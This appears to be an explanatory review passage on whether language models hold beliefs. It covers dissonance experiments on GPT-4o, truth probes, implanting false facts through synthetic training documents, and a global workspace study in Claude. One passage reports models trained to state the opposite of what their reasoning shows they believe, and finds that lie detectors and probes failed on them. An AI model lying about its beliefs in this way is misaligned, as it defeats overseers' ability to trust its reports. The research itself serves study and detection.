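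In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person. They say they had clearly described its behaviour as mimicry and had not suggested that it was sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

A more decisive experiment would vary choice and authorship together while keeping the essay identical. Researchers could insert the same essay into different conversations, either as the model's own reply or as another person's work, and after either a free choice or an order. They would also need a subject on which the model has a firm opinion, and essays both for and against that opinion. The explanations then make different predictions:

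| Explanation | When a free choice should increase the shift |
|---|---|
| The essay's tone carries over | Never |
| The choice prompt has an effect of its own | Whoever wrote the essay |
| The model predicts what such a writer would think | After its own essay, on either side |
| The model seeks consistency | After its own essay, if the essay contradicts its earlier opinion |

The first study and the critics' repeats of it used GPT-4o, released in 2024. The experiment should also include newer models, especially those that write out intermediate steps, because writing out steps reduced some of the biases described earlier and left others unchanged.

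### A large replication in people

In people, the evidence for the effect of choice came mostly from small experiments. In one from 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students to argue for banning alcohol on campus. The effect was very large (d = 2.40), but each group had only ten students. Two later reviews that combined many induced-compliance studies gave average effects of 0.81 and 0.51.

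Vaidis and colleagues based their replication on this experiment. Researchers at 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. Students were excluded mainly because they had guessed the purpose of the study or would not be at the same university the following year. At nearly all the laboratories, the essay was about a rise in tuition fees, and most students had given their opinion of the rise at least a week earlier.

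One group wrote arguments for the rise after an experimenter reminded them that taking part was "completely up to you". A second group wrote the same kind of arguments, but the experimenter simply told them to begin. A third group had a choice and wrote about other policies that the university might consider. The last column of this table uses a five-point scale and the others a nine-point scale:

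| Group | Felt free to decline | Support for the rise afterwards | Change in support | Felt conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the rise, with choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| For the rise, without choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Other policies, with choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Arguing for higher fees made students less opposed to them. Afterwards, these students supported higher fees more than students who had written about other policies did (d = 0.26). Having a choice made no detectable difference (estimated effect −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). An effect close to the averages in the earlier reviews is therefore very unlikely under these conditions.

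The result might still support Festinger's original theory, which was about inconsistency, not choice. Students who argued for the rise reported more conflict and discomfort than those who wrote about other policies. But if discomfort had caused the change, the students who felt it most should have become the most favourable to higher fees, and in the group with a choice they were the least favourable. This may be because the students who most opposed the rise felt most conflicted about defending it. Self-persuasion is a simpler explanation, since it requires neither discomfort nor choice.

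### Did the students without a choice feel unfree?

Other psychologists wrote commentaries questioning whether the experiment had removed the sense of choice. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) is the replication team's reply. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students without a choice rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. These students might have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case both groups would have changed their attitudes for the same reason. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer were more favourable to the rise after arguing for it. They also suggested that modern consent forms, which stress that taking part is voluntary, make it harder to create a group that feels it has no choice.

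Sleegers and colleagues compared the ratings with those in earlier studies and agreed that their group without a choice had felt unusually free. However, the corresponding group had felt even freer in nine of the earlier studies, and researchers had still interpreted those results as support for the theory. Students who strongly oppose higher fees may both feel less free when defending them and be less likely to change their minds, which could also explain Pauer's correlation. Among students who wrote about other policies, the correlation was reversed, which the theory does not obviously explain.

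The disagreement depends partly on how feeling free affects attitude change. If attitudes change more the freer people feel, the two-point difference between the groups should have had some effect. If a moderate sense of freedom is enough, both groups may have had it. Psychologists have not agreed which is right, so the replication does not refute the theory, and Sleegers and colleagues do not claim that it does. But the earlier evidence is also weak. Most of the studies they list had fewer than 30 people per group, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance for any of them.

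### Matching people or matching the literature

Lehr and colleagues treat the effect of choice as the human-like part of GPT-4o's behaviour. They call the shift without a choice atypical of people and suggest that a context window effect may explain it. In the replication, however, students changed their attitudes about equally with and without a choice, which suggests that the shift without a choice is more human-like than the effect of choice. GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice is closer to the results of the older published studies than to those of the largest experiment on people.

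GPT-4o may therefore have reproduced the published account of human behaviour. Lehr told Harvard that cognitive dissonance is not known to be embedded in language the way group-based biases are. But descriptions of it are common, because introductory psychology courses routinely cover the classic experiments. A model could have learned from them that choice increases attitude change, much as other models copied accounts of loss aversion they had just been given.

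This is only a hypothesis. The prediction about writers who choose their side would give the same result without any psychology textbooks in the training data, and if the replication's critics are right, people may show the effect after all. One test would reword the task so that it no longer resembles the published procedure but still offers a choice. If the effect depends on that resemblance, it should shrink. Another test would compare models with people on many classic findings, including some that failed in large replications. If models copy the literature, their results should match the original reports even where the replications found no effect.

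The most direct test would be to train two small models on the same text, but with everything about cognitive dissonance removed for one of them. If both models were equally sensitive to choice, they must have learned this sensitivity from something else, such as the way people ordinarily write about opinions they have chosen to defend.

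## Whether a language model's internal states are beliefs

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted with the essay it had just written. Whether the model had an opinion of him at all depends partly on what a belief is. On the representational view, believing something means having an inner state that represents it and plays a certain role, such as combining with goals to produce action. On the dispositional view, a belief is a pattern of tendencies. Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is thin tends to walk round it, warn her children and be surprised if a horse crosses safely, and no single inner state has to explain all of this. On the interpretationist view, people have whatever beliefs best predict what they do, assuming they are roughly rational.

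These views rarely conflict about people, but they can conflict about machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed a chess program that, according to a rival's designer, thought it should get its queen out early. This description helped to predict the program's moves, though the program contained no explicit rule to do so. An interpretationist can accept that the program had this belief, but someone who holds the representational view would find no state that represents such a rule. In language models, researchers who hold the representational view can look for beliefs in a model's internal activity, while interpretationists can test whether attributing beliefs to the model predicts its answers.

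### Four conditions for an inner belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for examining a language model's internal states to study whether it has beliefs. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, because someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows must think rain more likely. This method is hard to apply to a language model, which can't collect the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can record everything that happens inside the model and change any part of it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

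Accuracy requires an internal state to separate true statements from false ones on subjects the model should know about, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. This matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. Coherence requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. For example, it should classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way.

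Uniformity requires one method of reading the state to work across subjects. A state that separates true from false statements about numbers but not about cities would do poorly on uniformity. Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose someone wants to save money, and a model recommends a $50 record player over a similar one for $75. If researchers alter the state so that it marks "75 is bigger than 50" as false, the model should start to recommend the $75 one as cheaper.

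These conditions require more than a representation. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that some of what language models do depends on internal states that carry information about a feature and help cause reliable behaviour related to it. A state that represents the subject of a sentence could be one of these states, but it is not a belief. Yetman takes no position on whether any of the others are beliefs.

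### Truth probes and the problem of negation

To train a truth probe, researchers give a model hundreds of statements, each labeled true or false. They record the activity in one layer at the last token of each statement, then fit a classifier that predicts the labels from that activity. In a toy case with two units, whose activities are A and B, the classifier might compute a score of A − B and convert it to a probability of truth with 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A statement that produces A = 2 and B = 0.5 scores 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. Reversing the two values gives 0.18. Researchers then test the probe on new statements.

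In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on such tests. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added some, accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated statements.

This table shows how a probe could do well without detecting truth:

| Statement | True? | Do the subject and description belong together? |
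|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins can fly | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | Yes |
| Penguins cannot fly | Yes | No |

A probe that detected only whether the subject and description belong together would classify the first two statements correctly and the other two incorrectly. If half the statements were negated, it would do no better than guessing.

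Collin Burns and colleagues tried using coherence instead of labels, looking for a direction in the model's activity that gave a statement and its opposite probabilities adding up to about 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile. Many properties other than truth reverse when a statement is negated, including whether most Westerners believe it, so coherence alone cannot identify what the model believes.

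Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for truth directions by subtracting a model's average activity for false statements from its average activity for true ones. They also tested whether the model uses these directions. When they shifted the activity for a false statement along one, the model tended to treat the statement as true, and the reverse shift made it treat true statements as false. This is better evidence of belief than a probe's accuracy, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

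The evidence for uniformity was weaker. In some cases, plain and negated statements about cities had different truth directions, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against a single truth feature. Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They reported two directions in several models, one that separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and another that reverses for negated statements. These correspond to the last two columns of the table. A probe trained without negated statements cannot distinguish the two directions.

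Even a probe that handles negation may detect something other than truth, such as whether a statement is widely accepted. Researchers need statements with undisputed answers to train and check a probe, and the true statements among these tend to be widely accepted too. Researchers cannot check the probe on disputed questions, such as whether humans have free will, where a model's opinion would be most interesting.

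### Implanted facts

One way round this difficulty is to give a model a belief that is neither true nor widely accepted, then see what changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. One was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the Llama model on the mixture. For comparison, they also tried persuasive prompts and a method that edits the weights responsible for a particular fact.

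They assessed how deeply a model held a belief by how widely it applied the claim, how well the claim survived challenges and how closely its internal representation resembled that of a true statement. To test how widely the model applied the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Both the trained and the prompted models generally used implanted claims in such tasks, though they used the most implausible ones less. The targeted changes did poorly throughout.

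The researchers told both the trained and the prompted models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, but the trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model of it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Training models to accept whatever facts appear in the prompt worked better than prompting alone, but the resulting beliefs still gave way to push-back more easily than facts implanted directly by training.

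Training worked best for plausible events, such as a golfer turning down a new league, and much worse for claims that contradict basic science, where it worked worst. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. This looks more like two habits, each triggered by a different kind of request, than like a belief.

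An ordinary truth probe usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did so for prompted models too, although those models abandoned the claims easily. The probe may therefore have detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation rather than a settled belief.

Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They used training to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects they had left alone. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim did not necessarily show that the model disbelieved it, because one probe relied partly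 on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems, and the artificial documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

It is debatable whether resistance to argument should count as a sign of belief. A belief should change with the evidence, and a model that sticks to its cake recipe despite every good objection does badly by that standard. But the model was trained on 40,000 documents supporting the recipe, and a person who had read them might be equally hard to persuade.

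Lie detection raises a related problem, since a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors, two of which probed models' internal activity. When prompts told models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. But both probes, and a detector based on output probabilities, did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. The fourth detector, a judge that read the reasoning, still did well, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

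### Belief in brain scans

Herrmann and Levinstein compare a truth probe to a brain scan that shows whether someone believes a claim. Neuroscientists have run similar experiments. In 2008, Sam Harris, Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen used fMRI to scan 14 adults as they judged whether written statements on subjects from mathematics to religion were true, false or undecidable. Statements the participants accepted produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is also involved in reward. Those they rejected produced more activity in several other areas, including the anterior insula, which is associated with disgust.

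A 2009 study by Harris and others separated belief from subject matter by comparing 15 committed Christians with 15 nonbelievers. The groups gave opposite answers to religious statements, but in each group the ventromedial region was more active for the statements its members accepted. This is some evidence of uniformity in people. In 2011, Pamela Douglas and colleagues trained classifiers to tell belief from disbelief in fMRI recordings, and the best classifier was right 92% of the time.

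These studies show what happens when someone accepts a statement, but not what the person believes. The same region would be more active whether the accepted statement was about Paris or about penguins. Its activity may also reflect a pleasant feeling of agreement, or the decision to answer "true", since participants had to report each judgment. Because the researchers only recorded activity, they could not test whether the brain uses it, as Marks and Tegmark did with the internal states of language models.

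Scanning people while they judge a statement also leaves out most of what they believe. You believed that Paris is in France while you were asleep last night, so something in your brain must preserve the belief when you are not thinking about it. Most neuroscientists would look for it in the synapses, but nobody has read a particular belief from them. In 2024, researchers published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, taken from a patient during surgery, which contained roughly 150 million synapses. The map shows which cells connect, but not what each cell's activity means. A single belief probably depends on many synapses, each of which probably contributes to many other memories.

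Neuroscientists can label cells that are active while a mouse learns to fear a place, then reactivate those cells with light and make the mouse freeze somewhere else. They know what the memory is about because they created it, just as Slocum and colleagues knew which facts they had implanted in a language model.

Language models remove the practical obstacles. Researchers can record every unit, inspect every weight, repeat a conversation from the same starting point and undo any change they make. But seeing the weights is not enough to understand them, so researchers usually find out what a model has stored by giving it statements and examining the activity they produce. The poor results of targeted editing suggest that changing one belief in the weights is still difficult.

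### Predicting a model's decisions from one number

The interpretationist view requires no search for an inner state. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict its other answers. They asked nine models, from a small Gemma 3 model to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to decide whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

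Each model answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases of each kind. It estimated the probability of the outcome in three prompts and made a decision in the other 13. Most of the decision prompts gave the stakes in one of three equivalent ways. In one version, the model should act if the probability is above 20%. In another, missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm. In the third, a bet wins four points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

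Smolin and Wilder assumed that a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. For decisions, they used this formula:

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The values of α and β set the level of belief above which the model is more likely than not to act, and how sharply its behaviour changes there. If this level is 20% and β is 2, the model acts half the time when z is 0.2, about 94% of the time when z is 0.5 and about 16% when z is 0.1. With a larger β, it would act almost always above 20% and almost never below it.

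The researchers fitted the formula on some cases. For each new case, they inferred z from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the remaining answers. Predictions also remained accurate for a wording or a kind of problem that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

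Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The strongest models also acted when their degree of belief was close to the level the prompt specified, however it was worded. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision, as a cautious person might.

A calculator that estimates the risk of kidney disease might pass much the same test. If it recommended action whenever the risk exceeded a threshold, one number would predict all its decisions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their results show that the models' answers are coherent enough for "belief" to be useful for describing one-off decisions with two possible outcomes. Interpretationists and their opponents disagree about whether there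 is more to belief than that.

### Inconsistent answers and the missing believer

Critics reply that a model's answers depend too much on wording to express beliefs. A model may assign an event a 60% probability and then reject a bet that would gain two points if the event happened and lose one if it did not. But perfect consistency can't be necessary for belief if people have beliefs, because people also respond differently to equivalent wordings and, as with the bank clerk, break the rules of probability.

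This reply works only if the inconsistencies are limited. We can attribute beliefs to people despite framing effects because most of their beliefs hardly change from one question to the next. Smolin and Wilder found that the best models were nearly this consistent but weaker ones were not, so the objection may be right about only some models.

Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model has beliefs. A chat assistant will argue that the Earth is flat if a user asks it to play someone who thinks so, and will argue the opposite in the next conversation. An actor does the same without changing her mind, so role-play alone doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. If it has them, something should stay fixed while the roles change. The experiments with implanted facts suggest that something can, because models usually gave up claims introduced by a prompt when challenged but kept plausible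 claims introduced by training.

It is also unclear what would hold the beliefs: the trained weights, which every conversation shares, a single conversation, or the character that the model plays in it. Smolin and Wilder examined this by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times and asking for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which line of reasoning came before. Answers given after one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions made after another, but answers from the same line usually predicted them better.

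A model's weights seem to supply a starting opinion that each conversation can develop differently. A person's opinion also changes as she thinks, but she normally remembers her conclusion the next day, whereas a model usually starts each new conversation without the conclusion it reached in the last one. Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to require that beliefs be stable over time, since philosophers do not agree that this is necessary even for people.

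### Whether models ought to be consistent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether norms of reasoning apply to language models. We usually consider inconsistency a fault in a believer, and someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational. A toaster cannot be irrational, because no norm of reasoning applies to it.

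Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that truth is the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective in a way that a daydream is not. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states to predict text, whether or not the text is true. A false picture of the world would serve this purpose better than a true one if it predicted the text better. The text also contradicts itself, so a model that has learned it well should reflect the contradictions. The researchers conclude that models with only ordinary pretraining do not generally have beliefs, and that coherence norms do not apply to them. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give the internal states a new purpose, so the norms may apply to a chat assistant.

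Herrmann and Levinstein reject a similar argument, that a model trained only to predict text cannot really know anything. They think it confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for believing truths, but keeping track of the truth helped them reproduce, and it may help a model predict text in the same way. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and reply that the truth would still be only a means of predicting text. But for humans, the truth might likewise be only a means of reproducing, so they need a further reason to treat the two cases differently.

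Their view also makes belief depend on a model's history. They hold that training on text chosen for its truth can produce beliefs, but training on text that merely happens to be true does not. So two models could have identical weights and give identical answers, but only one would have beliefs. An interpretationist would reject this, because attributing the same beliefs to both models would predict their answers equally well.

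To apply norms about degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to measure them. They propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of agreeing and disagreeing:

degree of belief in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.63 to agreeing that Paris is in France, 0.07 to disagreeing and 0.30 to avoiding the question. Its degree of belief that Paris is in France is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.07) = 0.9. By the rules of probability, its degree of belief that Paris is not in France should then be 0.1, which researchers can check by asking the model about that claim too. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, the formula would not work for a model that lies.

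### A global workspace in a language model

An answer to such a question is a report, and people can report only a small part of what their brains are doing. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where the other processes can use it, so the person can talk about it and reason with it.

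Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They measured how small changes in a layer's activity affect the words the model produces then or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gave them a direction in the layer's activity for every word in the model's vocabulary. The directions that are strongest at a given moment identify the words the model is disposed to use, even if it never uses them.

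For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps changed the answer as expected 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

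To test whether these directions had a special role, the researchers also found a representation of each intermediate concept by another method and split it in two. The part made up of word directions accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials. This fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the word directions in later layers.

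The model did not need the word directions for every task. When it read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model therefore had information about the language that guided its writing but did not determine its report. If some belief-like states work this way, questioning a model will not reveal all of them.

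The model resembles the brain in function, and only partly. In global workspace theory, specialised processes compete for the workspace, and loops between brain regions keep its contents active. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processes in the model, which, like other transformers, has no such loops. They observed some competition but do not know whether it resembles the sudden, widespread activity that marks entry to the workspace in people. Their method looks for activity that affects words, which partly builds in the link with verbal report. The link with silent reasoning is more informative because the method does not build it in. The method can also miss concepts that no single token names. In one test of whether different tasks could use the same direction, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials.

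Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their involvement makes it more likely that the experiments tested the theory fairly, but it is not a substitute for replication by other laboratories.

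Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences, and their results do not show that the contents of the workspace are beliefs. When they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared among the word directions. The model was representing an idea, as someone does in a daydream, and the idea was neither true nor false. The swaps are strong evidence for something like Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, but belief also requires the model to treat a claim as true.

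Researchers could study how accepting a claim differs from entertaining it by combining the workspace method with implanted facts. They could train one copy of a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F and ask another copy only to imagine it. If the same words became active in both copies but affected their estimates of a bakery's costs differently, the researchers could then look for what causes the difference.
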